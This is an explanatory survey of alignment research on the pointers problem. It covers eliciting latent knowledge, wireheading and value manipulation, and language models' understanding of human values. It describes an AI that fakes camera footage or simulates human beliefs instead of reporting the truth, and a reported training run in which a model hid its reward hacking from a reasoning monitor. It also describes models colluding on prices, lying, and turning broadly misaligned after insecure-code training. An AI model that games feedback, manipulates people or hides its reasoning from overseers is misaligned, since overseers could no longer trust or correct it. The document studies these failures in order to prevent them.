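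The theory's own examples do little to settle the question. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026), a researcher learning the theory complained that its developers keep returning to gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate is about such concepts. The researcher proposed using a fixed list of examples that ranges from balls, oranges and a particular dog to monogamy and consciousness.

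Readers suggested additions, including chairs and honesty. Chairs vary so much in shape that they may have in common only that one person can sit on them. Honesty shows how a value concept can fall outside the theory altogether. Someone who sets a trap with poison that ants mistake for food deceives the ants, but few people would call this dishonest. A wartime ambush is a harder case, partly because calling something dishonest usually implies that it is wrong. Two people could agree about where the soldiers hid, what the enemy believed and what happened next, but still disagree about whether the ambush was dishonest, and no further observation would settle it.

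## Feedback that rewards what the overseer believes

Even if an AI's world-model contains a variable that matches one of our concepts, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, the developers still have to train the AI to report that variable or act on it. Their training signal comes from a process such as a person pressing a button, a rater marking an answer, or a sensor giving a reading. Any such process can go wrong, and an AI can earn a high score by predicting its output, including the errors.

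For example, suppose raters write the answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 20 answers wrong. An AI that always gives the true answer matches the key 980 times, while one that always gives the raters' answer matches it 1,000 times. If the developers find the 20 mistakes and remove those questions, both AIs get a perfect score. As with the labels in Demski's bridge-building example, better data can at best let the truthful AI tie with the other.

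Demski thinks that almost any kind of feedback has a version of this problem. In the discussion under *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, he describes the mistake as treating the process that generates the feedback too literally as the truth or value it was meant to teach. Turner had doubted that wireheading matters for ordinary reinforcement learning, because a trained agent may never come to care about reward. Demski replied that the difficulty is more general. Training based only on outputs can't distinguish an AI that has learned the intended concept from one that models the feedback process. The feedback won't discourage an AI that starts to model the process, though this doesn't show that an AI will start. Demski recommends checking every proposed training method for its own equivalent of wireheading.

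### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known analysis of this failure. It describes an imaginary vault whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

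Like the search that turns up siren worlds, this search may select plans that only look good, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or feeding false pictures to the camera. The owners could install more cameras, but that would start an arms race with their own security system. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the AI what is happening. If the predictor can work out that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a robber tampers with it, it must represent the tampering somehow. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is how to train an AI to report what it knows in this sense.

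The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones. But at least two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the points that contain the diamond and picks the matching description. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

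| What happens | Label from a human | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft behind an obviously fake picture | No | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft behind a perfect forgery | Yes, if anyone labelled it | No | Yes |

Careful trainers leave out cases like the last one, because they can't be sure of the answer. Both reporters fit the remaining labels exactly. If a forgery gets into the training data with the label "yes", the human simulator fits the labels better.

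This is a narrow version of the pointers problem. Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be in a vault, and nobody has to decide what people value to check whether it is there. Christiano and colleagues chose such simple questions so that a wrong answer would be obvious.

### Two fixes and their counterexamples

ARC tests ideas by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" look for a plausible situation in which it fails. One such situation, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. Christiano and colleagues set this standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

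One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, so the translator has an advantage.

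The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses human concepts but reasons with them more thoroughly than any person, so it checks for all 100 flaws. Its answers match the operator's labels. Later, the AI running the vault may corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows about. The reporter will not detect this because none of its concepts cover it. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that ordinary training may discover facts much more efficiently than any assistant can explain them to people.

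Another proposal keeps the original labels but penalises the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads from the predictor. The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. The translator needs only the location of the diamond, which the predictor usually works out earlier. If the predictor takes 100 steps to produce the footage but has worked out by step 40 that the diamond was stolen, the penalty would be 40 for the translator and 100 for the simulator.

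The counterexample is a very careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will take it only if nobody can ever find out. Suppose the predictor has worked out by step 20 that the camera is rigged. It then knows that people will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is there or that people will believe it is. This reporter needs 20 steps, half as many as the translator, and gives the wrong answer if the robber takes the diamond. Training could favour this shortcut if the shortcut ever saved computation on the easy cases.

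Later proposals had similar difficulties. One was to penalise any reporter that would help another system predict what people believe, since the human simulator must contain a good model of people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe an obfuscated human simulator that defeats this test. Its model of people is so scrambled that extracting it would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

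These counterexamples show that the proposed methods don't rule out a human simulator, not that training would produce one. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Elicitation research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proved a general version of the argument about labels. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one that the AI itself considers most probable. An evaluator can reward only the answer that looks most probable from the evaluator's position. For a question about a variable $Y$, these are

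$$\text{honest: } \arg\max_y P_{\text{AI}}(Y=y \mid \text{what the AI observes})$$

$$\text{rewarded: } \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid \text{what the evaluator observes})$$

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that is optimal for the training objective in all situations will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that is indifferent between equally capable AIs *may* still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

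The theorem about perfect feedback means that training cannot guarantee an honest AI, though it may still produce one. The theorem does not apply to methods that favour honest AIs on some basis other than their behaviour. For example, Friedl and colleagues suggest examining an AI's internal workings as future work. They also assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables and understand each question in the same way. This assumption excludes the ontology mismatch that makes the cases of depression and ghosts so difficult, but even without that mismatch, honesty is not guaranteed.

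Training may favour honesty by default, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. In a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, stronger models trained on labels from weaker ones avoided some of the weaker models' mistakes, all of which a perfect simulator of the labels would have copied. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take this as a sign that a model may ignore errors that look like noise next to a concept it already has. They expect systematic errors to persist more, since a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can account for many labels at once.

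One method tells the model how good each piece of feedback is by including a description of the evaluator in every training example. At deployment, the developers describe an ideal evaluator and hope that the model will behave accordingly. In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the reward for accepting wrong answers varied with how suggestible the evaluator was. With accurate descriptions, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without them. But three of the nine training runs failed, leaving the model with its original tendency to agree.

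This test was easier than ELK. For the less suggestible evaluators, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so the training already included feedback that favoured honesty and descriptions that identified that feedback. In a test closer to ELK, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels and 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles. Both tests also depend on the developers knowing how their feedback is flawed, and developers can't label a forgery they have never detected.

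Other researchers study models trained to hide things. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of such models. In one, a model's replies fit its knowledge that the user is a woman, but it denies knowing this when asked. An AI auditor then tried to find out what each model knew. In every setting, the most effective techniques let the auditor write the opening words of a reply for the model to complete. Methods that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. This is encouraging for cases where a model has learned a simple denial of something that people can easily put into words. A human simulator is different, because it would complete the reply with more of what a person would believe.

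### Three levels of wireheading

Unlike a reporter, which only answers questions, an AI that acts can also change the process that scores it. Demski distinguishes three levels of this problem.

At the first level, which he calls easy, an agent seizes its own reward signal. Suppose an AI gets one point for each patient it cures. It can treat patients and cure 70, or rewrite the scoring program to output 1,000. An agent that maximises the reward it will *receive* prefers to rewrite the program. Daniel Dewey's *observation-utility* agent scores plans with its current utility function instead:

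$$\text{reward-seeking: } \max_{\text{plan}} \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{received}} \mid \text{plan}] \qquad \text{observation-utility: } \max_{\text{plan}} \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{now}} \mid \text{plan}]$$

If $U_{\text{now}}$ counts cures, treatment scores 70 and rewriting the program scores 0, because the new program cures nobody. An observation-utility agent in charge of the vault would therefore leave its utility function alone, but it might still forge the camera's pictures because that function applies to what it observes. To remove that incentive, designers have to define utility over the diamond instead of the footage, which brings back the pointers problem.

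At the hard level, the utility function refers to a person's values and the AI changes the person. Suppose a woman wants to write a satisfying novel, and the AI can help her only part of the way, for 3 points. It could also persuade her to prefer watching television, which it can supply perfectly, for 10 points. If $U_{\text{now}}$ means "whatever she turns out to value", persuading her scores higher. Dewey's design doesn't help, because the utility function stays the same and only the woman changes. An AI with a complete record of her present values could pursue those, so the incentive to change her arises only while it is still learning them.

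Demski's very hard problem assumes that no precaution can rule out such influence. His examples are deliberately strange, such as an AI that can travel back in time to alter the person whose values it serves. He uses them to separate designs that depend on manipulation being impossible from designs in which the AI would not try to manipulate anyone. He wants to find a principled design of the second kind.

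### Remedies for manipulation

An AI could serve the values a person has at this moment. Nothing it does can change what she values now, so it can't gain by manipulating her. However, its goal changes whenever her values do. If she wants to learn the piano on Monday and has lost interest by Thursday, it will book lessons and then cancel them. On Monday it may also try to stop her from losing interest, if that is what she wants then. Demski regards this as a reasonable compromise, because the AI is only as inconsistent as the person, and nobody can fully serve someone whose own wishes conflict.

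An AI that serves the person as she was when she activated it has a stable goal, but is harder to correct. If she activates it at 25, it will still be serving her 25-year-old self when she is 60. It may manipulate her, or stop her from switching it off, on behalf of her younger self. If it works properly, it will do so only where her younger self would have approved, but that does little to protect her if she has learned better in the 35 years since.

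Both remedies would fail if the AI could travel in time. Steiner replied that an AI could treat the person's present values as fixed and judge every plan by them, even if the plan would change what those values had been. This seems right for an AI that already has a full record. But an AI that is still learning has to rely on what she later says she wanted on Monday, and it can influence what she says. It would need to recognise that her answers to its leading questions are poor evidence.

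A third approach, which Demski tentatively credits to Armstrong, is to delete the manipulative causal paths from the AI's model before it chooses a plan. The AI then plans as though it could not change the person's values, and so sees no benefit in trying. Someone has to decide which paths count as manipulative, and a good argument and a clever advertisement both work by changing someone's mind. Demski adds two further problems:

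- If a person would adopt any value the AI suggested, cutting the path leaves the AI's guesses about its own suggestions. If it thought it was 70% likely to recommend chess and 30% likely to recommend gardening, it would serve a 70–30 mixture of the two, whatever she might have chosen without it.
- The edited model makes false predictions. Suppose Sally, whom the AI must not manipulate, is in a room with Ben, and both are equally easy to persuade. The AI expects an announcement to make Ben leave and Sally stay, so it plans to speak to her alone. In fact, both of them leave.

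The last remedy is to treat all feedback as fallible evidence. An AI that did this would learn nothing from pressing its own reward button, just as people learn nothing about their weight from pushing the needle on the scales. Demski says the idea resembles one in an early document by Yudkowsky, but he thinks the document does not contain enough to make the idea work.

Suppose that someone pressed the reward button by mistake in five of 1,000 training episodes, and that the AI could foresee these mistakes. The hypothesis "reward is whatever the button delivers" predicts the reward in every episode. The hypothesis "reward follows success at the task, with random errors in 0.5% of cases" fits less well, and the data favour the button hypothesis by about 50 trillion to one. A prior preference for the task hypothesis would have to exceed those odds to outweigh the data, and would have to be stronger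 still with more data.

A better version of the task hypothesis, that reward follows success except when someone presses the button by mistake, also predicts the data perfectly, so it ties with the button hypothesis. The AI then needs to know which presses were mistakes, and it can't learn this from the rewards. Somebody has to supply a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Demski suggests giving the AI feedback on how it thinks, telling it that the button hypothesis is a wrong interpretation of its goal even though it predicts well. That feedback is also fallible, so the AI must not treat it as a gold standard either. This is the only remedy of the four that doesn't depend on blocking the AI's influence, but it is the least developed, and it requires people to know how the AI is interpreting its goal.

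### A penalty on written reasoning

Today's language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a way to give such feedback. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google did this by accident in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

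Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to about 80.

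A model that stops mentioning shortcuts avoids the penalty just as well as one that stops taking them, and may also keep whatever reward the shortcuts earn. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, which makes the reasoning more useful for monitoring.

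### Objectives defined inside the world-model

Written reasoning is an output, so a model can change it without changing the underlying computation. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* instead proposes finding the relevant concepts inside an AI's world-model and defining its objective directly on them. It argues that this would solve both the pointers problem and ELK, even if the AI's plans and goals remained unreadable. Developers could then fine-tune the AI towards those concepts. Or they could keep only the world-model and train a new decision-making system on top of it. This would avoid any bad goals the old system had acquired.

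The proposal assumes that the AI shares our concepts, an assumption that the natural abstraction hypothesis only partly supports. It also assumes that the AI keeps its knowledge in one place and in a consistent format, so that people can decode it as a whole. The essay's argument is that facts from different areas affect one another. For example, an AI that argues with someone while playing chess against them should combine what it knows about both activities, because a heated argument may distract its opponent.

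The essay acknowledges that the evidence from language models is mixed. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it treated the tower as being there when discussing the tower, but did not mention the tower when discussing Rome. Editing what a model "knew" about cheese did not carry over to particular cheeses. The essay predicts that more capable AI will have a unified world-model, or that researchers will find one they have so far missed. Current models are far more capable than those in the experiments, so these results are weak evidence about them either way.

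Even with a tidy world-model, developers would still have to choose the right variable. An AI that predicts people well will represent both whether the diamond is in the vault and whether people believe it is. The two agree in every case that people can label confidently, so a search for the variable that best fits the labels may return the wrong one. Looking inside the world-model does allow new tests. Developers could run it on an imaginary world with a vault and no people, where a variable for human belief should have nothing to track, much like Demski's earlier suggestion of judging bridges in worlds without labellers. But a variable for what people *would* believe if they were watching might still pass this test.

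Training can also corrupt a variable that developers have identified correctly. If they reward an AI for a high reading on its internal "diamond is safe" variable, and training can alter the world-model, the easiest way to raise the reading may be to alter what produces it. This would repeat Google's result inside the world-model. Freezing the world-model prevents this, and the essay's plan for a new decision-making system takes roughly that approach. But the new system will then search for plans that the frozen model rates highly, including ones it rates highly by mistake. The frozen model also can't learn from those mistakes, and the essay accepts that an extracted model would remain only as capable as it was when it was extracted.

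Christiano and colleagues sketch a similar plan with a more modest objective. They imagine that the cheapest way to produce a very capable AI is to train it to bake delicious cakes, and that the finished AI takes over the world to make everyone give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, people would try to obtain the knowledge that such training produces without training the cake-maker. They would then translate that knowledge into human terms and use it to score possible futures, favouring those in which people are safe, keep their options open and can decide later what they want. Christiano and colleagues think this would require only answers to mundane questions about what happens to people, and that ELK is much of the difficulty. The plan therefore needs far fewer pointers than a full account of human values would, but each must still refer to what happens to people, not to what people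 would believe.

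## Whether language models that understand our values settle the matter

In the discussion under Wentworth's 2020 post, AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the possibility that people could simply tell an AI what they want instead of searching it for the right internal variable. He expected an advanced AI to understand very well what he meant by his English words, and to know what a more intelligent version of him, with more coherent concepts, would want those words to refer to. He asked why this understanding wouldn't solve the pointers problem. Language models have since made his question much more pressing.

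### Knowing what someone means

Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often he pushes a certain button. He tells it that he will push the button if it designs a fusion power generator for him. The AI may know exactly what he means, including that the generator should be safe. But it was trained to get the button pushed, so it will still give him a design with unintended side effects if he is unlikely to notice them until after he has pushed the button.

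Ngo agreed, but thought this was a different problem. Wentworth had defined the pointers problem as finding what corresponds to a person's concepts in another world-model, and Ngo answered that an English sentence identifies it. He used the term *motivation problem* for getting the AI to care about what the sentence describes.

Ngo imagined four aliens to show how far understanding what people mean can be from doing it. One obeys any command it understands, and another learns to obey if somebody rewards it. A third would acquire human values only through neurosurgery, and a fourth only after millennia of selective breeding. If a pointer has to be good enough to get the alien to do what people mean, it could be a sentence, a set of labelled examples, a cluster of neurons or a thousand years of supervision. Ngo thought this made "pointer" sound more like a whole alignment plan. Wentworth answered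 that the task is essentially the same in each case. The command has to cover everything the speaker cares about that the alien wouldn't guess, the rewards have to match what people intend in every respect, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons.

A language model that follows instructions looks a lot like the obedient alien. A later reader of the exchange pointed out that if someone asks a robot running such a model to pass the butter, it picks out the butter on the table and doesn't go looking for butter further away. The reader concluded that the problem of telling an AI what we really mean was more or less solved.

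Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, had disputed Ngo's premise. He argued that an AI might have a very deep model of fusion generators that leaves out most details of construction and captures only the most efficient way of doing fusion. A person's concept is more concrete and includes safety guidelines, but the AI and the person would use the same words. Shimi compared this to physics, where the word "gravity" has stayed in use through successive theories that explain it quite differently.

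This objection is weak for ordinary requests to current models, which learned words from how people use them. It is stronger for an AI that has developed its own scientific concepts. People could ask that AI whether a generator without radiation shielding was what they wanted, but they would have to know which questions to ask.

### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, showed that specifying human values was easier than many people had expected. He addressed the argument to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation.

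Barnett separated two tasks. One is to produce an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. The other is to get an AI to care about maximising that function. He claimed that GPT-4 was close to completing the first task, and that MIRI researchers used to think both were hard.

GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and use its answer as an adequate "human value function". The function has to be explicit because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent.

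Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, that alignment was easy, or that MIRI had expected AI systems not to understand people. Many replies still responded to the last claim as if he had made it, and Barnett complained that all three researchers had done so. He later accepted that his careless wording had made the misreading predictable.

His evidence about earlier expectations included an essay by Yudkowsky about someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be further from the building's centre, and the wish comes true without saving her. The person didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt, or many other things they value. Soares had used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4 could easily identify both outcomes as ones nobody wanted.

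Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because the more information it takes to specify a wish, the more has to go right when somebody tries to make an AI *prefer* that outcome. Putting the information into the AI's predictions doesn't make the AI prefer the outcome. This is a serious point about alignment, but it doesn't refute Barnett, who had treated motivation as a separate and unsolved task from the start. The fusion generator example doesn't refute him either, since its designer fails only in motivation. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have such good language skills so early.

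A better question is how the function could be used. One critic pointed out that a very short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Bensinger asked whether the advantage was that a model could produce huge numbers of new moral judgements without anyone hiring thousands of people. Barnett said he wasn't arguing that the function would be useful, only that it had been easier to get than expected. But the advantage Bensinger described is real, since developers already use models to judge other models' outputs during training.

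Another commenter thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say they value when asked, while the MIRI researchers meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, the conclusions people would reach after much learning and reflection. GPT-4 could report what people say they value about as well as a random person could. Working out what they would conclude after that reflection might take new moral ideas, which could be as hard to find as new ideas in science.

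In a related reply, Soares argued that a model may know to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but nobody can work out from that which futures are worth optimising for. He didn't think ordinary people could answer that question directly either, though careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing to a process of reflection rather than its result. He thought the process would have to be theirs, because small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could lead to very different conclusions. He also predicted that a next-generation model trained only on data from before 1990 would not propose anything like extrapolated volition if asked what superintelligent machines should do.

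Barnett answered that many tasks require much less. An AI looking for a cure for cancer has to know that it mustn't kill the patients, but it doesn't need a complete theory of value, and Yudkowsky had recommended building such limited systems first. On this point, Barnett's claim holds for limited tasks, but not for an AI that decides what the whole future should be like.

The argument is weakest against the objection that a model's judgments are themselves a proxy. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett how he would use the function. Barnett's rough plan was to have a model score outcomes and to train an agent on the scores. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction. Kokotajlo then imagined that the trained agent later reads a paper containing harmful text that the scoring model would mistakenly rate very highly. An agent whose goal was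 to score well would produce that text, even though its training was over.

This can matter even when the judge is good. If 100 of a million possible plans are excellent, a model might recognise all 100 but also rate one in 1,000 of the others as excellent. It would be right about 99.9% of the plans, but about 1,000 of the 1,100 it rated excellent would not be. An agent that picks any plan with the top rating will usually pick a bad one. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, added that the same values might be safe in a chatbot but not in a robot, which has many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and ours.

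Barnett accepted that optimising a human-level specification to the extreme could produce "weird bugs", and that overseeing superhuman AI was an unsolved problem. But his post also described the task as specifying a utility function that one can optimise *safely*, and GPT-4 didn't come close to solving that. He was largely right that GPT-4 met his other standard, which was to match an ordinary person's judgement of ordinary outcomes.

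### Selecting a character

Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting preferences and having them may not fit language models well. As one commenter on Barnett's post observed, GPT-4 is useful because predicting a helpful answer is basically the same thing for it as giving one. If so, describing a good character to a model might give it the motivation to act like that character, as well as the concept of one.

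Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a theory of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In pre-training, a network learns to predict text. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and David secretly wants the same job, the network has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It therefore learns to simulate a huge variety of characters, or *personas*. In post-training, developers reward some of the answers an "Assistant" gives to a user and discourage others. According to the theory, this mainly refines the network's model of one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

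Each training example therefore acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose the network gives a 95% probability to an honest Assistant and 5% to a malicious one. The honest one would slip a security flaw into a user's code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of such a flaw, the probability of malice rises to about 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both characters would have complied equally often, it would stay at 5%. (Marks and colleagues think that treating training as pure Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong, but the example shows the direction of the effect.)

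Experiments fit this pattern. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds can state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. A description of a behavior can also be enough to produce it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told it to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

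Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of spreading misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. It existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

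For the pointers problem, the main attraction of using a language model's existing understanding is that it may reduce the information needed to specify human values. Demski's list of component problems included the need to direct an AI towards those values with only a small amount of information. If a network already contains a detailed concept of a decent and competent person, a modest number of examples may be enough to select it. Selecting that concept also brings in the person's judgements about cases the examples don't cover.

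Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. Models sometimes behave in ways no person would, such as confirming that 3 + 5 = 8 in their reasoning and then denying it in the answer. The researchers attribute this to the network portraying the Assistant badly. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a bad portrayal. Marks and colleagues also warn that the features researchers can interpret may mostly be those inherited from pre-training, which would make the internal evidence look stronger than it is.

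Understanding the Assistant may not be enough to predict the whole system. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and portray the Assistant only as long as that served them. At the other, it might be a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to the characters. Marks and colleagues also describe a case in between. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics came up. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives the user, which a perfect pointer to an honest character would not prevent.

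The theory may also become less accurate as developers do more post-training, which gives a network more opportunity to acquire goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues consider this possible but had not noticed it happening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Intent as the foundation

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason is that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

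Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of OpenAI's updated Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company defines it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what someone intends.

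This is a pointer by description. The Spec sets some firm limits, but it mostly refers the model to the people it is working for instead of listing good outcomes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from earlier in 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. If models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what was good for society, the company would be making very broad moral judgments. The approach therefore doesn't require anyone to work out humanity's extrapolated volition.

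However, an intention is a latent variable too, and a model can influence it. Demski's example was an AI that finds it easier to turn an aspiring novelist into a television viewer than to help her write. The value of human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, seems to rule this out. That description is about as good as anyone could ask for, but whether a model learns what it describes, or only what looks like it to raters, depends on the training. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and is exploring new training methods.

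Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". The Spec therefore describes a named character, much as the sentences about Pangolin did. The Pangolin experiment suggests that such a description could directly affect behaviour if OpenAI included it in the training text.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example can separate two readings of a rule only if they give different answers. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and it has already left, obeying the user's intent, seeking approval and using common sense all lead to the same answer. But suppose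 a user who has said for months that she wants to work less asks the model to clear her weekend for a work project. Her instruction conflicts with her long-standing wish, so an example like this would show which of them counts as intent under the Spec.

### Judgement and conduct in unfamiliar settings

Barnett based his comparison between GPT-4 and an ordinary person on the model's generally reasonable answers to ethical questions. "About as good as a human" also doesn't specify which human. Both kinds of reward model, those that scored "Love" highest and those that scored "Freedom" highest, depending on their base model, could have passed such a test.

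Marks and colleagues report an experiment in a setting very different from anything in post-training. In a message they wrote, a user tells the model that a coin flip will decide its task: calculating a probability with dice if the coin lands heads, or writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's text instead of replying as the Assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, whereas the network before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

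The model's preferences therefore carried over to a situation it had not been prepared for, which is encouraging. But they also distorted a prediction, since a fair coin lands tails half the time whatever the stakes. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to use a model as a neutral source of predictions and add the values separately. The experiment also can't show whether the Assistant's traits were appearing in other text or the network had acquired preferences of its own.

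Other results show that good judgement doesn't guarantee good conduct. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations when it was told to maximise profits in a simulated business. Such a model would presumably condemn both practices if asked about them in the abstract. Lu and colleagues found that some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, can also make a model behave less like its Assistant persona.

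Training can make good behaviour more robust. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text produced a better-behaved assistant, while descriptions of malign ones had the opposite effect. OpenAI has tried to train models to carry beneficial traits into new situations. In posts reproduced on Sulat, a website that catalogues AI models, the company reports that the resulting model was harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with adversarial prompts but still followed helpful instructions. It also reports preliminary evidence that the model resisted harmful fine-tuning.

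In all these cases, people can say what the right behaviour would have been. These tests can't cover questions on which people have no settled view, such as whether each copy should have a vote if someone could make a million copies of herself. A model's answer may sound sensible, but there is no agreed human answer to compare it with.

### Characters without precedents

A superintelligent AI would face many questions like that. In March 2026, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argued that selecting a good persona would therefore fail as a plan for superintelligence, even if the persona selection model is roughly true. Bostock, its author, accepts that the approach works reasonably well today. For example, if a robot running Claude is heading for the coffee machine and a baby is in the way, a friendly persona makes the model less likely to come up with the plan of kicking the baby aside,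 and leads it to reject that plan if it does.

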